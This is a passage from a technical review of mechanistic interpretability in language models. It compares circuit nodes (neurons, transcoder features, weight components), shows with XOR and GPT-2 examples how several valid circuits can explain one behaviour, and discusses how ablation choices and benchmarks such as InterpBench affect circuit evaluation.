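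The number of connections was harder to reduce. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but not of 100,000 edges.

The paper then put the Dallas question to the version of Llama trained for conversation. Its method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into six groups much like Anthropic's: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some descriptions match the group only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

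The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as it did in Haiku, so the steps from city to state to capital appear in both models. Only the "state" group never changed the top answer. The agreement with Anthropic is partly due to selection, because people who knew the earlier graph chose 23 of the 257 neurons and a separate factor for each group.

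A further experiment left the researchers fewer choices. They varied one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind, and in most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had computed the state and that this neuron helped produce the capital from it.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons. Their comparison kept the neurons with the highest activations, whereas the neuron circuits keep those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect, so the two results are compatible. Neuron circuits also need no second model and have no reconstruction error. If most neurons have one main meaning, as Cammarata argues, they should also become easier to label. But the paper acknowledges that a fairly complete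 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Pieces of the weights as nodes

Neurons and transcoder features both describe activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which looks for one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. For example:

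[3 1; 1 3] = 2 · [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate rows. On the input (1, 1), the last matrix gives (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the output. On the input (1, −1), the other matrix gives (0, 0). So each of these inputs uses only one of the two components, although both are always part of the weights.

A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. Braun and colleagues train the components so that as few as possible matter on any input, while a second network predicts which ones matter. The model should give the same output when any combination of the components predicted not to matter is partly or wholly removed. Testing only the removal of all of them at once would not be enough, because two components might contribute 5 and −5. Removing both would change nothing, but removing one would change the output, so both should count as important. During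 training, an algorithm searches for the removals that change the output most.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It produced 9,972 components that are ever used, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. Many have recognizable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to punctuation. Braun and colleagues used the components to build attribution graphs, and edited by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

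Larger transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones, which is a common problem with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", but no feature active on all twelve. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. By contrast, when Braun and colleagues varied the maximum number of weight components eightfold, the number in use hardly changed, which is some evidence that the components reflect structure in the model rather than the maximum chosen.

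The reconstruction is still imperfect. With only the important components, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8 to 12% of its training. When the search for damaging removals ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the divergence from the model's predictions rose from 0.83 to 25. Braun and colleagues think complete resistance to such removals might not even be desirable, so it is unclear what score a correct set of components should get. The components were also more accurate than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objectives.

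In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced all of a model's attention and MLP matrices with products of sparse matrices, followed by some retraining. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimer (2026) examined single weights in a model trained to have few nonzero ones. They could briefly describe what 12 to 31% of the weights were for.

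### How the node changes the circuit

| Node | Case | Size | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Indirect objects in GPT-2 small | 26 heads | What the MLPs do |
| MLP neuron | Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B | 257 neurons | Why heads attend where they do |
| Transcoder feature | Typical pruned graph | Often hundreds of features | Why heads attend where they do, and the error nodes |
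| Weight component | Average text position in a small model | 205 components | The remaining loss in accuracy |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Still, the circuit of 26 heads has far fewer nodes than those with hundreds of features, partly because one head can do several jobs. Smaller nodes are easier to label individually, but someone then has to group them.

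The grouping brings back some of the judgement that automatic tracing was meant to avoid. In a prompt about an acronym, three features are active that respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the initial D matters there, but the differences might matter in a text about electronics. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases.

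Pruning involves a similar choice. For another acronym, a 236-node graph accounted for 87% of the input to its important nodes, a 55-node graph for 70%, and a 27-node graph for 58%. Nothing in the model determines which of these graphs is its circuit.

### Why a head attends where it does

Fixing the attention weights makes attribution simple, but it can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's first graph for this prompt showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It did not show why a head attended there, which is the main point of the 2021 account of induction heads.

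Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. A head's score is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is approximately a sum of features, with activations a and directions v, then

score(i, j) ≈ Σ a_f a_g (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g)

where f runs over the features at position i and g over those at position j. The full formula also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. With 200 active features at each position, one score is a sum of 40,000 terms, so the researchers look at the largest.

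At the last "Aunt", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". Other heads had earlier carried "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", mostly by matching a first name with a title before it. This circuit has the same two stages as the simple induction circuit, but its matching depends on the meanings of words as well as on the tokens themselves.

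The extension also helped explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The first graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. The new graph showed that heads attended to that option because of "correct answer" features. Weakening these features on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's answer.

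Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of cross-layer transcoders to find out which heads carry each connection. This makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, and they may hold only near the prompt under study. The formula also explains the attention score for only one position at a time, although attention depends on how that score compares with the scores for other positions.

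Weight components can also help explain attention, because a single component can span several heads. In their small model, Braun and colleagues found one query component and one key component that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing the query component greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query components had little effect. A circuit with heads as nodes would represent this shared mechanism as several partly similar heads.

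### When the substitute works differently

Sorting algorithms can produce the same ordered list in different ways, and a transcoder can likewise produce an MLP's output by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same features. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responded to this input as a whole and produced its output. The original network has no such feature. It appeared in the transcoder because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

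The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature has activation ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), adds this amount to each of the first three outputs, and is the only active feature. On (1, 1, 1) it gives the correct (1, 1, 1). On (0.8, 1, 1) its activation is 0.8, so it gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), while the network gives (0.8, 1, 1). Checking only the repeated input would not reveal this error.

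Olah proposes penalizing the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the network's to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this removed the extra feature, although some of the other features remained slightly off. Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, and expects the responses not to match perfectly in a real model with superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that they can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. Its toy network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. The transcoder can instead detect combinations of all four inputs in the first layer and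 write the final answer directly into the second. It gives the right output for all 16 input combinations with no active features in the second layer.

This bias makes the shortcut from Dallas to Austin more doubtful than the route through Texas. A tool that tends to skip steps could create a false shortcut, but it is unlikely to have added the Texas step, which the swap in Haiku supports independently. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar on the Copenhagen prompt, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, an effect the cross-layer graph could not show.

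### Replications, and one graph per prompt

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs. By August 2025, people had made over 7,000 of them on the website Neuronpedia, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The review includes a replication of the Dallas case in Gemma-2-2B. The resulting graph also contained "Texas" features followed by "say Austin", as well as shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

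Other cases agreed less well with earlier work. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Using cross-layer transcoders, researchers at Goodfire found a collection of features that act as narrow rules. One is active only when the first year ends in a number near 11. Another favours even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. An earlier study had described a mechanism with less specialized parts. The joint review suggests that the rules are probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders represent computation.

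Addition raises the same doubt. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. The last digit comes from features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6.

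Other researchers have found that language models can represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. The attribution graphs do not show this helix. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so they may break a helix into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, with the graph's features acting as coarse and fine versions of the same method.

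A graph of one sum, such as 57 + 39, also cannot directly show whether the model adds all numbers in the same way. The joint review compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. The helix was found by studying many sums together, and the review proposes to get around this limit by merging graphs from related prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of this for addition by tracing connections among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of those connections were interpretable, which was rarely the case when they looked across all kinds of text.

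## Exclusive-or networks and the many valid circuits for one behaviour

The addition table and the helix may describe the same way of adding, or a model may add in two ways at once. Nobody can check every possible account of how a large model does arithmetic, but exclusive-or is simple enough. The network in the opening section counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Another network with two hidden neurons gives the same answers:

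d1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

d2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = d1 + d2

Here d1 is active only when x1 alone is on, and d2 only when x2 alone is on. The output adds d1 and d2, as in the simplified dog-head circuit. We call this the difference network and the earlier one the counting network.

The networks give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, but we can tell them apart by their hidden neurons. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same hidden activations in the difference network but not in the counting network. The outputs can also differ if we allow inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0.

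### Two circuits in one network

It is hardly surprising that two networks need two explanations. But one network could contain all four hidden neurons:

y = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(d1 + d2)

Suppose any output above ¼ counts as a yes. If we set d1 and d2 to 0, h1 and h2 still give the right answer on every input. If we set h1 and h2 to 0 instead, d1 and d2 do too. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six give the right answers. Two of these, {h1, h2} and {d1, d2}, contain no unnecessary neurons, and they have no neurons in common.

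One circuit can also have several interpretations. In the counting circuit, h1 could stand for the number of inputs that are on, or for "at least one input is on". Under the second interpretation, the circuit computes "at least one, but not both". If we record only whether the output is yes or no, copying activations of h1 or h2 from one input to another never distinguishes the two interpretations.

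In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough for a computer to test every candidate explanation. They covered the two main strategies for explaining a network, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls bottom-up and top-down. Researchers working bottom-up find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. Those working top-down start with an algorithm that could do the task, then look for parts of the network that match its steps.

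Neither strategy led to a unique answer. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarize the results, several circuits made no errors, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched one network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. The search was exhaustive, so the ambiguity came from criteria that too many explanations met, and better search methods would not have removed it.

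### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternatives in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Their method trains a score for each edge, which determines whether the edge stays in the circuit. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

loss = errors on the task + size of the circuit + success of the remaining edges + overlap with earlier circuits

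The last term pushes each new search away from the edges that earlier searches chose. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the model's total. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share, but only 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of the two circuits. When Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

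Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the main ones. In their view, the alternative circuits coexist in the intact model. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they ran each circuit with every other edge set to 0, a state the intact model is never in. Training the edge scores may find edges that can do the task in that state but don't do it in the intact model.

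Two results suggest that this happened. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model preferred the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit therefore seems to work alone but not alongside the model's other edges. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges. In the account by Wang and colleagues, the information that a name is repeated crosses at least four edges, from the input through a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the output, so a three-edge circuit must do the task differently.

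*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons like those researchers use to explain a language model's answer, and tested every subset of each group in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This makes sense if a small effect is enough to decide an uncertain answer, since more sets of neurons can then produce that effect. In one experiment, setting neurons to 0 led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

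### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Parity extends exclusive-or to longer sequences by asking whether the number of ones is odd. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to compute parity. Each network reads a sequence one digit at a time and carries six hidden activations forward. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

He and colleagues used an interchange test to find which hidden units carry the parity. Suppose a network processes 110, which has an even number of ones, and separately processes 100, which has an odd number. The experimenters copy the activations of some units from the second run into the first, then feed the network 010. If those units carry the parity, the network should output "even", as it would for 100010, rather than "odd", as it would for 110010. The interchange accuracy of a set of units is the share of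 all 512 such combinations for which the network gives the expected output. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose accuracy exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.9, it was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one.

He and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture whose training differed only in the random seed. For each model, they took the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects on the indirect-object task and tested all 16,384 subsets. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a sentence in which the other name was repeated, and checked whether the model switched to the other answer.

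| Model | Accuracy of best pair | Accuracy of best three | Size at τ = 0.90 | Size at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

Circuit size depends heavily on the threshold τ. Raising τ from 0.90 to 0.91 would add a head to the circuit in three of the six models. In one model, the circuit size at τ = 0.95 went from 2 heads to 3 and back to 2 during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97%.

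Small samples make this worse, because the best of hundreds of candidate sets may have passed by luck. Estimating accuracies from 100 prompts, He and colleagues would have accepted claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they would still have accepted them 16% of the time. They therefore developed a test that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough. The number of interventions it needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. For the model with seed 81, whose best pair is well above 0.90, the test typically took 391 interventions to confirm that two heads are enough. Confirming that three are enough in GPT-2 small took 93,916.

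Requiring the smallest set removed the ambiguity here. At τ = 0.90, each model had only one smallest set among its 14 heads, and in the five seed models no other pair among all 144 heads passed. In GPT-2 small, this set is three of the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. This match is reassuring, but it also shows that the test identifies only part of the circuit. It finds the heads that carry information about the repeated name to the last word, but not the heads that detect the repetition or copy the answer.

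Circuits of different sizes can also implement the same algorithm, since one model may use three heads to pass on the information that another passes on with two. In four of the five seed models, the pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, so these four may well work in much the same way.

### A formal definition

Proving how many circuits a behaviour has requires a precise definition of "circuit". Sun and Toneva define a circuit of a model h on a set of inputs S as a causal graph with m components that takes inputs from S. Each component has a numerical value computed from the input and earlier components. Some path must lead from the input to an output component whose value equals h(x) for every x in S.

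This definition requires the graph to produce the right output but barely constrains how it does so. The graph is still a circuit if we add a component that does not affect the output, or if we rewrite a component and correct for the change later. In the counting network, for example, replacing h1 with u = 2·h1 and the output with ½u − 2·h2 gives another valid circuit. A graph whose only component is the whole model also qualifies. Some of these differences are trivial, but the definition also accepts both the counting circuit and the difference circuit, each as a circuit of its own network, and it cannot be used to determine which one a given network uses.

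### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Requiring the smallest circuit would exclude unnecessary components, but Sun and Toneva don't require it because finding the smallest circuit is intractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* for networks made only of layers of neurons, like the MLPs inside transformers. Even for a single input, deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is even harder if the circuit has to work on all possible inputs.

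Keeping the network shallow does not help in general, and no fast method is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Counting the valid circuits is also intractable, so researchers usually cannot find out how ambiguous an explanation is. He et al. could test every subset of a group of 14 heads, but all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Practical algorithms therefore may not find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a network that outputs the exclusive-or of six nodes. Node v1 equals x2, nodes v2 and v3 both equal x1, nodes v4 and v5 both equal the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and v6 is always 0. Equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x2, and v1 alone would be enough. But an algorithm that removes one node at a time, as ACDC does with edges, removes v6 and then stops with five nodes, because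 removing any one of them would change the output.

The paper distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", each stricter than the one before:

| Requirement for a faithful circuit | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing some node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Removing any set of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 |
| No smaller circuit works | v1 |

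Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 give the right output. No node belongs to all 16, so this network has no essential core that every correct explanation shares.

The loosest requirement for a minimal circuit is easy to meet, but the circuit may contain many unnecessary parts. If a computer removes nodes in a fixed order, it can find a point where the circuit breaks by repeatedly halving the range that must contain that point. With the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests, whereas ensuring that every edge is necessary could take around a billion. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC gives useful results because it is well suited to this loosest kind of minimal circuit.

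These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because existing methods often return unfaithful or oversized circuits.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuits also change with the examples used to find them, but a guarantee against this is possible. *Certified Circuits* runs a discovery algorithm on 1,000 random selections from the examples, leaving out each example with probability p. The method includes a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and rules it out if it is absent from more than that share. Any other component counts as undecided, and the circuit omits it too.

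In the main experiments on images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Suppose someone adds a photograph to the examples. About 60% of the selections leave it out, so it can change the result in at most 40% of the runs. A component that appeared in more than 95% of the runs will still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. In general, this majority is safe against r additions, removals or replacements, where

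r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Leaving out 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but the discovery algorithm would then work only with a very large set of examples. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the 1,000 runs only estimate the true shares. It does not cover undecided components, which could enter the circuit when the examples change.

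In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits recognized their class in 95% of cases, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. They kept 34% of the network's units, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. In GPT-2, certified and ordinary circuits for the indirect-object task both had perfect accuracy, but the certified ones used fewer than half as many edges.

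A stable circuit may not be the right one. An algorithm that always returned the whole network would be perfectly stable, and two algorithms could each return a different stable circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that circuits are faithful over a continuous range of inputs, rather than under changes to the examples. Such a proof would fail if the circuit behaved like the difference network and the model behaved like the counting network, because the two networks give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5). But exact proofs of this kind are so far feasible only for small models.

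### Stricter tests, equivalent circuits or several explanations

One response to this ambiguity is to require that a proposed algorithm match the network's internal workings as well as its output. Under a standard called causal abstraction, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect on the network as changing the variable has on the algorithm.

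In the network with four hidden neurons, neither small circuit meets this standard. Suppose we run the network on (1,0) but give h1 and h2 the values they have on (1,1). If the counting circuit were the whole explanation, the answer would change to no. But d1 still contributes ½, so the answer remains yes. The circuit of d1 and d2 fails the corresponding test for the same reason. The explanation that does meet the standard is that the network computes exclusive-or twice and adds the results.

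Under causal abstraction, several algorithms can match the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found. The result also depends on how freely researchers may match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network. If a match may involve any calculation, that calculation can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, causal abstraction then rules out almost no algorithms. Allowing only simple matches, such as weighted sums of activations, makes the test stricter, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables in that form.

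Another response is to count equivalent circuits as one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this view of the interchangeable circuits they found in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva go further and compare different models without first identifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then test whether a model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 0 means the model's own variants are always more similar, and a score near 1 means the test can't distinguish the two models.

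Sun and Toneva first tried this method on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter, so the method still depends on finding a correct circuit.

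Equivalence between circuits also needs to be tested in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often claims about a model changed when analysts made different but defensible choices. It also tested the objection that the resulting circuits might be interchangeable, and found that they were not.

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid ways the model can do the task. This is reasonable for questions on which the circuits agree, but they may make different predictions about edits. In the four-neuron network, the difference circuit predicts that removing h2 will change nothing, but the network then wrongly outputs yes for (1,1). The counting circuit predicts that error correctly, but it also predicts that removing h1 will make the network output no for (1,0), and the network still outputs yes. An explanation that includes all four neurons predicts both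 results correctly.

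## Networks built so that a circuit can be checked

The counting and difference circuits are easy to judge because we wrote down the whole four-neuron network. Nobody has such a description of GPT-2, so when a GPT-2 circuit passes a test, we don't know whether the test is reliable. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to carry out an algorithm chosen in advance, and tried the tests on those. Others have trained networks with so few connections that a person can follow a circuit weight by weight.

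### Planting a known algorithm

A tool called Tracr translates short programs directly into transformer weights, so the resulting transformer has a known circuit. But most of the transformer's weights and activations are 0, and it has no superposition, so a method that works on it might fail on a trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained more realistic transformers to imitate the compiled ones. Their procedure has five parts:

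1. Assign each component of the program to a component of the new transformer, such as an attention head.
2. Run both on one input, but give a program component and its partner the values they have on a second input.
3. Adjust the transformer's weights so that its output moves towards the program's.
4. Make the same kind of swap in a component that has no partner, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct.
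5. Train on ordinary runs as well, without any swaps.

Gupta and colleagues added the fourth part to an earlier method. Without it, a transformer trained to output 3x + 2 could compute 3x in the planned place while one spare head adds x and another subtracts it. The output would be right, but ablating either spare head would change it. Gupta and colleagues found that the earlier method did leave spare components that affected the output.

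Training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on the validation inputs. The collection has 86 transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The other carries out a simplified, three-step version of the indirect-object circuit.

In these networks, the correct circuit consists of the components that correspond to parts of the program. A discovery method succeeds if it ranks the edges of that circuit above all others. Researchers usually score a method as Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC, by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

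The planted circuit is correct only in a limited sense. Training ensured that components outside it don't affect the output when they are given activations from another input of the same task, but they may still contribute something constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these components' activations with their averages, the output stayed the same, but setting them to 0 changed it. They say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable.

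On 16 of these networks, ACDC found the planted edges about as well as a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation. Plain attribution patching did much worse. Gupta and colleagues consider the networks an easy test because each is small and does only one thing. They argue that a method that fails on them should fail on large models too. But plain attribution patching relies on gradients, and training these networks to perfect accuracy seems to have made their gradients very small, so the method may have failed for a reason peculiar to these networks.

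### How a wrong circuit can score well

An unsuitable replacement for the excluded components can disable the right circuit, so that a wrong one scores better. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, and picks the first if this score is positive:

score = g·p + q

Here p is 1 or −1 and always indicates the right answer. The factor g is 2 on every text. The last term, q, is a cruder clue that is also 1 or −1 and agrees with p on three texts out of four. Since g·p is 2 or −2, it always outweighs q, so the model is always right.

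Now compare a circuit that keeps only p with one that keeps only q:

| Replacement for everything else | Circuit with p | Circuit with q |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a random other text | Right 100% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
| Zeros | No preference | Right 75% of the time |

When activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another text, g is still 2, so p determines the answer. The circuit with q then receives an unrelated p, which outweighs q, so the circuit is right half the time. When the activations are replaced with zeros instead, g·p is 0 whatever p is, and the circuit with p favors neither answer. Someone who tested only with zeros would therefore choose the worse circuit.

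We could say that g belongs in the circuit, although it carries no information about the answer. Using activations from other texts is not always safe either. If g varied between texts, the circuit containing p could receive the wrong value of g.

### When faithfulness misranks two circuits

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They call the cause context distortion, because the circuit's components receive inputs that they would not receive in the intact model. They used ten planted circuits and four published ones from pretrained models. The published circuits identify indirect objects, complete year ranges, complete Python documentation and predict the letters of an acronym.

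They first made variants of each circuit, without using a discovery algorithm, by swapping some of its components for an equal number from outside the circuit. They swapped from one component up to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random variants at each level.

Each circuit then got two scores. Faithfulness measured how close its output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence. Agreement measured how often it gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts or, for the years, how often it gave a valid year. The agreement test always replaced excluded signals with signals from other prompts, while the faithfulness test replaced them with signals from other prompts, averages or zeros. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with lower agreement has higher faithfulness.

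When both tests used signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of the pairs of variants on the published tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3% on the planted ones. On the published tasks, choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by a median of one percentage point, or about three of the 300 test runs for each circuit, so some of these cases may be due to chance. But the loss was at least five points for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs.

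Changing only the replacement in the faithfulness test had much larger effects. On the task with years, using zeros raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is about what random ranking would give. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness had 25.5 points less agreement on average. On the indirect-object task, the misranking rate was 24.7% with averages, 19.5% with zeros and 6.1% with other prompts.

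When the replacements came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked at most 9.3% of the comparisons between the planted circuits and their variants, with average losses of about a third of a point or less. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked 72% of the comparisons in one network, with an average loss of 61 points. This fits what Gupta and colleagues found, that zeros also remove constant contributions from spare components.

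Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task: plain and refined attribution patching, ACDC, and a method that trains a mask over the edges. They compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found. These are the misranking rates on the four published tasks:

| Discovery method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
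| Refined attribution patching | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Mask training | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

These rates do not show which method finds the best circuits. On the indirect-object task, refined attribution patching has the higher misranking rate in the first column, but it averages more than 98% agreement, compared with less than 86% for mask training. Good circuits can be harder to rank because they differ less. In the first column, the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Replacing the KL divergence with the logit difference or the probability difference hardly changed the overall rate.

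To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, but with up to 50 attempts per pair, some corrections could be due to chance. A useful comparison would be how often the same search spoils a correct ranking. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

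Agreement with the model can't by itself show which circuit is the planted one, since a circuit can give the right answers by another mechanism. On all ten planted tasks, refined attribution patching found circuits that agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. To run the planted circuits edge by edge, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component, which for one task meant 587 edges instead of 30. Many of these edges could probably be exchanged without harm, so some of the circuits that were found may still contain the important planted edges.

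Changing the ablation can reverse which circuit discovery method looks best. One practical response is to report several scores, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs six checks on a circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test checks whether the right components are in the circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests claims about what those components represent, by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claims are true.

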